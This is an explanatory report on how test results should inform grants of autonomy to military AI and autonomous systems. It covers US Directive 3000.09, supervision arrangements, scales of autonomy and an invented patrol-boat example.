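# Deciding how much autonomy a military AI system may have from its test results

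## Autonomy, testing and the decision that joins them

Armed forces are buying vehicles, boats, aircraft and software that can do part of their work without human control. Before such a system enters service, testers run it in simulations, in laboratories and in closed areas of land, sea or airspace, and record how it behaves. Someone must then decide how much it may do without a human. Some threats, such as incoming missiles, arrive faster than a person can respond, so restricting the system too much can defeat its purpose. But allowing it to do too much can let faulty software harm friendly troops or bystanders. Most public documents on the subject come from the US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War.

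Passing tests does not settle how much autonomy a system may have, because the evidence comes from one version of the system, in conditions the testers arranged, at the points they sampled and on the measures they chose. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that such evidence supports a claim about the system in service only as far as each of these matches operational reality. They write about agentic AI systems, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and information. Their current example is Agent Network, which the Department of War launched in June 2026, promising "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Its AI agents search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The same reasoning applies to simpler machines. If a boat crosses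 a harbour safely forty times in summer, that is no evidence of how it will handle ice.

The decision-maker issues a grant of autonomy, which permits a system to perform a specified function, in specified conditions, under a specified kind of human supervision.

### Autonomy and AI

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, distinguishes autonomy from AI. A system is autonomous when it carries out a delegated task without outside control. AI is the ability of machines to do things that normally require human intelligence, and it is one way to achieve autonomy. A program that sorts photographs for an analyst uses AI, but the analyst still decides and acts. An autonomous vehicle may be able to run on hand-written rules, without machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from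 data. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which can lead them to run the wrong tests.

The Department of Defense publishes separate guidance on developmental testing for AI-enabled systems and autonomous systems. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) appeared in February 2025, seven months before the guidebook on autonomy. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing for both, but it also defines them separately, and describes autonomous systems as having "the authority to make decisions independently". People confer authority, so under this definition a machine becomes autonomous partly through somebody's decision. The terms are less settled for weapons. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, has its own definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous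 weapons" means.

AI and autonomy also call for different measures. A measure of performance records how well a component does its function, such as the share of images that a vision program labels correctly. A measure of effectiveness records how well the whole system achieves its mission, such as whether supplies reached the right unit in time. Testers judge AI mainly by measures of performance, partly because developers often build and test a model before anyone has decided what it will be used for. Autonomy is a delegated task, so the natural test is whether the system completed that task with its real hardware and software and the people around it.

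A system may be ineffective even if its components test well. The Department of Defense warns that delay, noise or a fault at one stage of the chain from sensing to acting can grow into a serious problem at a later stage. For example, a vision program may recognise a pedestrian correctly but too late for the vehicle to brake. The guidebook compares AI with an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test first as a subsystem and then as part of the aircraft in flight.

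### In, on and out of the loop

Supervision of an autonomous system takes three basic forms. With a human in the loop, the system can only recommend actions, and a person must approve or reject each one. The department also puts remotely piloted vehicles in this class, because a person's judgment is part of every movement. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The guidebook's example is an operator who monitors warehouse robots and can shut them down. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without oversight.

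These labels describe how a machine performs a particular function at a particular moment, so one machine can move between them in a single trip. The Department of Defense illustrates this with an imaginary ground vehicle that delivers cargo. The vehicle must see its surroundings, hear sirens, stay on the road, avoid traffic and animals, obey signals, and find its destination. One program learns from data and interprets camera video, another may plan the route using hand-written rules, and a third combines their outputs to brake, steer and signal. On clear roads, the vehicle drives without oversight. If it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over, stops and signals a control room, where a remote operator steers it through the single open lane. After the roadworks, it drives itself again.

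The vehicle therefore has no single level of autonomy, and the test team must examine at least four things: its driving on clear roads, its driving under remote control, the handovers in both directions (including whether it recognises roadworks soon enough to stop), and what happens when it calls for help and nobody answers. The department specifically tells testers to include that last case.

The labels describe an arrangement but not how well it works. The guidebook notes that in missile defence an operator may have too little time to respond, may trust the machine blindly, or may refuse to trust it at all. Richard and colleagues similarly point out that an operator of an agentic system can be present without exercising oversight.

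### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Richard and colleagues separate three activities that are often all called "testing". Testing itself produces data on how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. An official, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system, weighing that judgment along with operational need, cost and schedule. All three people may therefore have done their jobs properly when a tester reports that a system failed one trial in fifty, an evaluator judges that this misses the requirement, and an official still sends the system to a unit that has nothing better.

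In the United States the work also divides by stage. Developmental testing helps engineers learn about the system and improve it while they build it. Contractors and government teams carry it out, and it should start while officials are still writing the requirements, so that the requirements are measurable. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), in operational testing typical military users try out, under realistic combat conditions, a system representative of the ones that units will receive. Each military department has an operational test agency that reports directly to the head of the service, so it is independent of the programme manager, whose job is to deliver the system.

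The central criterion in operational testing is operational effectiveness, which the Department of Defense defines as a property of the unit equipped with the system, not of the system alone. The unit must be able to carry out its missions when an enemy interferes (contested conditions), when other traffic or signals interfere (congested conditions), and when regulations limit the available space (constrained conditions). A second criterion, operational suitability, covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training and other factors that affect whether the unit can use the system day to day.

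The two stages used to happen one after the other, followed by a decision on whether to field the system. The Department of Defense now wants them to overlap and to continue after fielding, because developers may update an autonomous system's software weekly or even daily. This makes it hard for independent testers to report quickly enough to be useful while taking long enough to be credible.

The decision belongs to a milestone decision authority, the official responsible for a programme's major acquisition decisions. A small Pentagon office above the test agencies, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, monitors operational testing in selected programmes and reports on it independently. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff of 94 cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg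 of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He described the eliminated functions as redundant and non-essential in his memo, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, reviewed the change in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that some processes had become simpler, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

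The office then took all its public reports off its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in an August 2026 letter, saying that openness about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons is one of the office's most important functions. Outsiders now have less information about what the tests of a fielded system found.

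Even a sound decision to field a system only puts it in a unit's possession. Someone must still decide what the system may do alone, and the answer can differ from one function to the next.

Much of the physical testing takes place on test ranges, which are controlled areas of land, sea, air or network where teams can try a system under safety rules. A range for boats might be a closed stretch of water with target craft, tracking instruments and a safety crew who can stop the trial. A cyber range is a closed network on which testers can attack copies of a system's software and communications without endangering anything outside. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports the release of a US manual that sets separate rules for cyber testing.

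### Trust and trustworthiness

Officials and the public often ask how they can trust autonomous systems. The Department of Defense distinguishes trust, a person's attitude that varies with experience, training and personality, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. The department puts effective performance first among the properties of a trustworthy system, followed by safety, security, reliability, availability and ease of maintenance. It adds others that matter more as human control decreases. People must be able to understand the system and take control when something goes wrong, and the system must report problems that it cannot handle.

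A crew's trust in a system can be higher or lower than the system's trustworthiness. A crew that has seen a hundred good runs may stop checking a system that is about to meet conditions it handles badly, while another may switch off a reliable system after one odd manoeuvre. Testing helps by finding out when a system works, when it fails and, just as usefully, when nobody yet knows. The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems also requires operational testers to evaluate how far users can predict and interpret a system's actions, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The decision to grant autonomy should rest on the system's trustworthiness rather than on a commander's confidence in it, though that confidence will affect how the crew use whatever permission they receive.

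### An invented patrol boat

In an invented example, a navy wants an uncrewed boat to patrol the approach to one of its harbours. The boat has four functions: navigating, identifying approaching vessels, warning them by loudspeaker and lights, and firing on them. A supervisor ashore sees its camera feed and can take control by radio.

Suppose that testers stage 1,000 approaches to the boat, and that 20 of the approaching vessels play attackers. The boat's identification software flags 30 vessels as attackers. It is right about 15 of them and wrong about the other 15, and it misses 5 real attackers. These invented results yield three quite different scores:

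- Accuracy, the share of all vessels that the software classified correctly, is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%.
- Precision, the share of flagged vessels that really were attackers, is 15 out of 30, or 50%.
- Recall, the share of real attackers that the software flagged, is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

A program that called every vessel harmless would also have been 98% accurate, so the high accuracy doesn't show that this one can identify threats. The other two figures alone don't determine what the boat should be allowed to do. Precision of 50% may be tolerable for warnings, because an unnecessary loudspeaker message does a ferry very little harm. If the boat fired on every vessel it flagged, half its targets would be harmless. The software and the score are the same in both cases, but the consequences of an error differ.

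The software's performance also depends on conditions. Suppose 800 of the approaches took place by day and 200 at night, with 10 attackers in each group. The software flagged 12 vessels by day, 9 of them attackers, and 18 at night, only 6 of them attackers. It therefore missed 1 attacker by day and 4 at night. The overall figures average over two situations in which the software should have different permissions. If the testers staged no approaches in fog or in a harbour crowded with fishing boats, the figures don't cover those conditions.

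Supervision also helps, but more with some errors than others. If the supervisor ashore must approve each shot, she may catch many of the 15 false alarms. She is less likely to catch the 5 missed attackers, because the boat sends her no approval request for them and she would have to notice them herself on the camera picture. How many errors of either kind she would catch depends on her workload, her screen and the time she has, none of which the identification test measured.

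A single score therefore cannot determine a single level of autonomy. The 98% came from one function in one mix of conditions, and the navy must also consider where the boat will work, who is watching and how much harm a mistake would do. Given these results, it might let the boat issue daytime warnings with a supervisor on the loop, but refuse to let it fire without a person's approval at any hour. The trial provides no evidence about navigation, since all 1,000 approaches tested the boat's ability to identify other vessels.

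## What the rules require before autonomy is granted

The strictest rules on granting autonomy apply to weapons. In the United States the main one is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It sets out what programmes' tests must cover and which senior officials must approve certain weapons.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Donald Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue another update to the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. Searches in early December 2026 found no public text of the update and no report that the department had issued one, though it may have done so without publishing it. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain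 the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), so Congress should learn of a revision even if it is not published.

The contents of the update are also unknown. The memorandum calls for "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", but it doesn't name any definition, review or test that the department should change. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

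### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be one flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of target, such as a model of tank. If an operator sends a weapon to destroy any tank of that model in an area, the weapon is autonomous because the operator hasn't selected its targets.

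Semi-autonomous weapons may still find, track and identify possible targets by themselves, rank the ones an operator has selected, and time the shot. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will detect only the targets they chose. The classification of such a missile therefore depends partly on how people use it.

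The Congressional Research Service describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop and fully autonomous weapons as having a human out of the loop. Weapons with a human on the loop also count as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input, even though a supervisor can stop them. AI is not part of either definition, so a gun that chose its targets by hand-written rules would also count as autonomous.

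In the invented example, the patrol boat could fall into either class with the same hull, software and test scores. It is a semi-autonomous weapon if the supervisor ashore picks each vessel that it may fire on, and an autonomous one if the boat picks the vessel and she can only call off the attack.

Every weapon in either class must allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, a commander can meet this requirement by assessing the area, deciding to deploy the weapon there and then letting it operate autonomously, rather than controlling it manually. The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that news reports have often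 got this wrong.

The directive has large gaps. It does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. It also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that this excludes the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

Software that helps to choose targets is harder to classify under the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that programs that combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike should count as weapon systems, separate from the drone or missile that delivers the force. Under the present wording, a department could buy such a program as a planning tool and treat it as exempt. Tan wants the definitions tightened but thinks their basic structure is sound.

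### Two senior reviews

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, so trials, exercises and experiments can go ahead without the second approval.

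The officials must verify seven conditions at each review. The main ones become more demanding the second time, when plans and designs are no longer enough:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over force | The equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably let them do so |
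| Failures | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Safeguards are in place, and a monitoring regime looks for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests to a standard that fits the possible harm | Tests have assessed the system in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

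The department is most concerned about unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The term also covers unacceptable levels of collateral damage. At the first review, the officials must also check that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The 2012 list did not include this condition.

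Four kinds of use are exempt from both reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment);
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again by engaging only materiel;
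- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

The department added the third exemption in 2023. Under it, the navy would not need senior approval for the invented boat to shoot down drones that were attacking the boat, as long as the supervisor ashore could stop it. The navy would probably need both reviews if the boat chose and fired on vessels heading for the harbour, because those vessels would have people aboard. A navy in doubt could ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes representatives of the offices concerned, for advice on whether the reviews apply.

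The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon which lost communications would not start selecting targets itself. The 2023 text has no equivalent rule, but a boat designed to keep choosing targets after losing its radio link would now count as autonomous and face the reviews.

Approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. If its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the new version must go through both reviews again.

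The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause excluded the legal review. The 2023 clause drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the military departments to have lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic urged the department to limit its use of waivers and make the reviews transparent. Congress has since required a yearly report to its committees, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

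### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The testing requirements apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from the senior reviews, whichever purchasing route the department uses. Each weapon must go through verification, which checks that engineers built it to its specification, validation, which checks that it does what its users need, and realistic developmental and operational testing. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, which nobody anticipated from the separate parts, and repeatedly attack the weapon's software to see whether it withstands the attacks.

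For weapons that use AI, testers must also establish that the AI is robust against its design requirements and that engineers can quickly reprogramme it on new data. Before fielding, the senior officials check that tests have shown engineers can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in service. The department evidently expects testing to miss some faults, so it requires programmes to keep collecting data and to test later changes.

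In 2012 the department wrote that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. In 2023 it changed "will ensure" to "will provide sufficient confidence". Officials reviewing a weapon once had to "ensure" that it met each condition, and now they must "verify" that it does. The 2023 section on testing still opens with the aim to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

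Those involved disagree about how much the revision mattered. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and said one aim was to make the language clearer. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, described the revision in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) as the first major policy update since 2012. Some requirements became stricter. Weapons must now complete an attack within an intended area as well as an intended time, and must work against enemies who take realistic countermeasures.

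"Sufficient confidence" also describes more accurately what tests can provide. Forty safe crossings make a forty-first more likely to be safe, but they cannot ensure it. However, "ensure" needed no further definition, while "sufficient" leaves open how much confidence is enough and who must have it.

### Why there is no pass mark

The directive sets its standards in words such as "sufficient", "appropriate" and "acceptable", and gives no number that a weapon must reach. Even minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job, since a weapon that never fired would have the lowest risk. The department does foresee numbers of some kind, because the under secretary for research and engineering must oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but the directive doesn't state what those thresholds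 are.

The closest thing to a general standard is that testing must be more rigorous when an unintended engagement, or an outsider interfering with the weapon, could have worse consequences. A jammer that might disrupt a friendly radio therefore needs less evidence than a gun that might kill a ferry's passengers.

The department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems cites Goodhart's law as a reason to avoid a fixed score. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Contractors who know the required score will work towards it, and they may reach it without improving what it was meant to measure.

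The invented boat shows how this could happen. Its software caught 15 of the 20 attackers in the trial, a recall of 75%. Suppose the navy had set a pass mark of 90%, or 18 attackers. The contractor could adjust the software to flag more vessels, so that it flagged 18 attackers and 100 harmless vessels. The boat would pass, but its precision would fall from 50% to about 15%. If it fired on every vessel it flagged, it would be far more dangerous than the boat that failed. A second pass mark for precision would prevent this, but the contractor could still tune the software to the types of vessel that the test range happened to own.

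The lack of a pass mark also has a drawback, because officials must judge for themselves how much confidence is enough. Two panels could reach opposite decisions from the same results without breaking the rule. Officials under pressure to field a weapon can decide after the trial that whatever it achieved was sufficient, and outsiders have no published standard to cite if they object. Goodhart's law is a good argument against one permanent score for all weapons, but a weaker one against thresholds that officials set for one system and one function before testing begins, especially if the testers keep the exact trial conditions from the contractor.

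### The manual for operational testers

Manual 5000.101, which the department issued in December 2024, gives operational testers more detail. It applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems in general, not just weapons, so it would apply to an uncrewed supply truck, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Its criteria are the usual operational ones, plus how well users can predict a system's actions. The manual also covers test data and how to measure human supervision.

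The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The exclusion of generative AI became important in July 2025, seven months after the manual appeared, when the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which make generative models. Testers can still apply the general criteria of effectiveness and suitability to a system built on one of these models, but the manual does not explain how to adapt their methods to a program that can give different answers to the same question.

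NSPM-11 may lead to guidance that fills the gap. It ordered the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI to the White House within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The White House is to review the methods, which will be published only "where appropriate", so some may stay classified. The memorandum also called for plans for an AI test range.

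### The dispute over speed

The Trump administration argues that military AI should be fielded faster because delay is itself a danger. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 promised an "AI-first" fighting force. In a speech that month, Hegseth complained of committee cycles that last months or years and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend).

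The argument is persuasive where soldiers face a threat that existing equipment cannot stop, because an untested system may then endanger fewer people than no system. On paper, the administration still requires testing. One of the memorandum's four pillars is "assurance", under which AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it rigorously. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance even outside the conditions a system was built for, which is a demanding standard. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise presents speed and responsible use as compatible.

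The timetable for fielding is tight. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to speed up adoption of drones and robots. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) calls for the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

One reason for caution is that the department does not always follow the guidance it already has. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that the GAO questioned officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including programs that identify targets. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three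 did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department, some were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a nonbinding memo. Still, Directive 3000.09 relies on monitoring after deployment to catch the faults that tests miss.

Staff shortages make the problem worse. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach its staff about responsible AI. By February 2026 it had filled three, and the GAO thought further hiring was unlikely. The operational test office, which Hegseth roughly halved in 2025, is even more directly involved. Under the directive, it oversees the standards for realistic operational tests, approves test plans for the largest programmes, and evaluates whether the tests of weapons under its oversight provide "sufficient confidence". A rule that relies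 on judgement needs experienced people to apply it, so these shortages weaken it more than they would weaken a rule with a fixed pass mark.

The department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, also disagreed about who should judge reliability. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department asked AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, including use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, granted that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, but said that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic went to court.

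As of April 2026 there was no public evidence that the department had put Claude or any comparable model in an autonomous weapon. Amodei's statement was therefore a judgement about a whole class of models, whereas the directive requires evidence about a particular weapon in particular conditions. Still, a developer may know of weaknesses that a test team would not think to look for. NSPM-11 later directed that no company should be able to block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on changes also protects test evidence, because if a supplier quietly altered a model, the department's test results would apply to a version it no longer had.

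A Senate committee approved provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI as part of the yearly defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's less detailed version, approved the same day Trump's memorandum appeared, would require the Pentagon to update the directive, taking many of the same issues into account. The association was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the new rules. A separate pending Senate bill, S. 4697, defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, which would make it easier to identify the person responsible for the weapon.

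The Congressional Research Service also raises the option of putting the directive's requirements into law. The department can rewrite or waive its own directive, but changing a statute would require Congress. However, definitions fixed in law could lag behind the technology, a problem that NSPM-11's yearly reviews are meant to solve.

### British and international rules

The United Kingdom's main Ministry of Defence rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), cover AI across the armed forces and the ministry, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers weapons whether or not they use AI. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a 2022 British policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under either requirement, a test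 team can't measure compliance until officials have decided, for each weapon, what a person has to do.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not settle whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Until governments agree on a text, each country decides for itself how much evidence it requires before a weapon may operate autonomously.

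## Turning a proposed autonomy into claims that can be tested

Whatever evidence a country requires, its testers need a statement that a trial could prove wrong. Proposals for autonomous systems rarely start with one. A sponsor may ask for a boat that "operates autonomously in harbour" or a vehicle with "level 7 autonomy", and a test team can't work out from either phrase what to test or what would count as failure.

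### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have used numbered scales since the 1970s to make such proposals more exact. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles. The scale's ten levels divide a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person decides everything and the computer only carries it out. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, recommends one, or selects one that the person may still ignore. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, which is roughly a human in the loop, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it, which is roughly a human on the loop. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts alone. It always reports what it did at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only if it judges that the person should know at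 level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

The scale describes who makes a decision and who is told about it, not how hard the task is or how well the computer performs it. A thermostat that runs the heating without telling anyone therefore ranks higher than a missile-defence system whose operator can veto each shot.

A working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began to address the question of difficulty in 2003. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes the group's method, which rates an uncrewed system on three axes: the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from people. The paper gives the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash but doesn't deserve a high autonomy level for that alone. On the independence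 axis, a machine scores about 1 if a person spends 66% to 95% of the time interacting with it, and 10 if that share approaches zero.

To score a mission, evaluators split it into subtasks, rate each subtask on a set of metrics and average the ratings. In one example, a subtask scores 6 on one metric and 8 on another that carries 20% more weight, and the composite is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2, or 7.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give 7.1, and the group had not settled whether weights should add up to a fixed total. It did agree that merging the three axes into a single number would oversimplify. For example, scores of 5, 5 and 5 have the same total as 2, 5 and 8 (a simple mission that the machine does mostly alone) and 7, 2 and 6 (a complex mission in easy surroundings).

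The framework was meant to help people specify requirements, compare systems and communicate, and the US Army's Future Combat System programme was its first main user. The framework has no axis for performance. Huang and colleagues leave tolerances, repeatability and safety margins to each mission's goals, so two boats could get the same three scores even if one hit the quay far more often than the other.

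ASTM's *Standard Guide for Unmanned Undersea Vehicles (UUV) Autonomy and Control* (2006) also uses three measures: situational awareness; decision-making, planning and control; and external interaction. ASTM, a standards body, wrote it to give developers and buyers of these vehicles a common language and to encourage compatible parts. The guide deliberately does not combine the measures into one index, and it excludes safety. ASTM withdrew it in 2015 without a replacement.

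### The case against designing to a level

The fullest official criticism of levels of autonomy is *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board's task force reviewed many department-funded studies on these levels and concluded that the studies gave designers little help and were even counterproductive.

Part of its complaint is that planners had misread Sheridan, whose levels described how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment. Planners treated the levels as steps of increasing difficulty and set milestones according to the computer functions each step seemed to need. But as the cargo vehicle at the roadworks showed, no single level describes the machine, because a mission consists of many functions, and people and computers can divide each one differently from minute to minute.

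The Defense Science Board also argued that defining levels leads programmes to spend money and attention on the computer rather than on the people who work with it. A programme trying to reach level 7 may neglect the screens and controls that show an operator whether the system is following the mission's priorities. The unit then needs extra staff to fill the gaps. In briefing slides, the board told the department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". It proposed that designers instead decide which functions to give the person and which to give the computer, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user, from the vehicle's pilot to the mission commander.

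In arguing against autonomy levels, the task force drew on its review of studies and programmes. It did not compare projects that used levels with projects that did not. Its case is strongest against using a single number as a development goal. It is weaker against ALFUS, whose creators had already rejected the single number and noted that a system's levels can vary during a mission.

Scales are still useful shorthand for who decides what, as in "level 6 for warnings, level 5 for firing." The ALFUS lists of what makes an environment difficult, such as sea state, light, radio interference and nearby structures, also make a good checklist for test conditions. But a claim of "level 6" can't be tested until somebody specifies which function it applies to, in what conditions, and how many seconds the person gets to object.

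### Describing a grant in five parts

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, 2020) defines autonomy for a task instead of for a whole system. In its example, a mine-clearing machine may be free to choose its path and decide which objects are mines, but not to remove them. The paper also separates decisions about goals, about what the situation is, and about what to do next, because testers must measure different things for each. It cautions against ranking these kinds of decisions by risk, since mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target can do as much harm as choosing a bad goal.

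A grant of autonomy for one task needs five pieces of information, and each produces a claim that a test could refute.

One part of the claim is the function, which should be a specific action such as "steers along the patrol route". "Operates" is too vague because it could cover anything the boat does. The claim is that the boat performs the action with no more than a stated rate of error.

The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the system may act. Setting one means claiming that the system performs well enough inside those conditions and that someone or something will detect when it is about to leave them. A limit is of little use if neither the boat nor its supervisor can observe it, as with "moderate traffic".

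Supervision covers who is watching, what they can see and stop, and how much time they have. Porter and colleagues point out that testers can learn how a system performs alone only if nobody steps in, and whether a person could step in successfully only if one takes part. A grant of autonomy that relies on a supervisor therefore needs both kinds of trial. They add that nobody knows before testing how much independence a system deserves, so the proposed supervision is a guess that the results may show to be wrong.

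The worst consequence of an error determines how strict the other limits must be, in line with the American rule that weapons that could do more harm need more rigorous tests. The stated worst consequence is also a claim that can be tested. If the navy says a steering fault can cause nothing worse than a slow collision, testers can try to produce something worse.

Finally, the grant must state how long the system may act, and over what area, without contact with a person. Errors can accumulate until somebody notices them. At 5 knots, a boat that has lost its radio link travels about 1.5 kilometres in ten minutes, which may take it into a ferry lane.

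### How requirements for behaviour go wrong

Test teams usually work from requirements that someone else wrote. Requirements for a crewed vehicle can leave a lot out because the crew will use their own judgement. For example, a navy doesn't need to write down that a helmsman must not steer through a swimming race. When a computer steers, the requirements have to spell out that judgement, and the Department of Defense warns that such requirements are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable.

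Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who don't specialise in autonomy may write that the arm "shall not contact objects" and also that it "shall grasp the tool". These requirements conflict, because the tool is itself an object. The engineers may try to fix this by listing the objects to avoid, but no list can cover everything that might be on a workbench. Or they may delete the detailed requirements as untestable, which leaves only a general statement that the designer can interpret in almost any way.

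A reader can often spot these faults in the test plan. If a requirement is too narrow, the plan has one scripted trial for each listed object and none for anything else, so the arm can pass every trial and still knock over a mug. If it is too broad, the testers must choose the conditions themselves, and the result depends on whether they picked a quiet day or a crowded one. If two requirements conflict, the plan contains a trial that the system can't pass, and somebody has to waive the failure. If a requirement is untestable, its pass criterion is often left blank or replaced by a note that an expert will judge.

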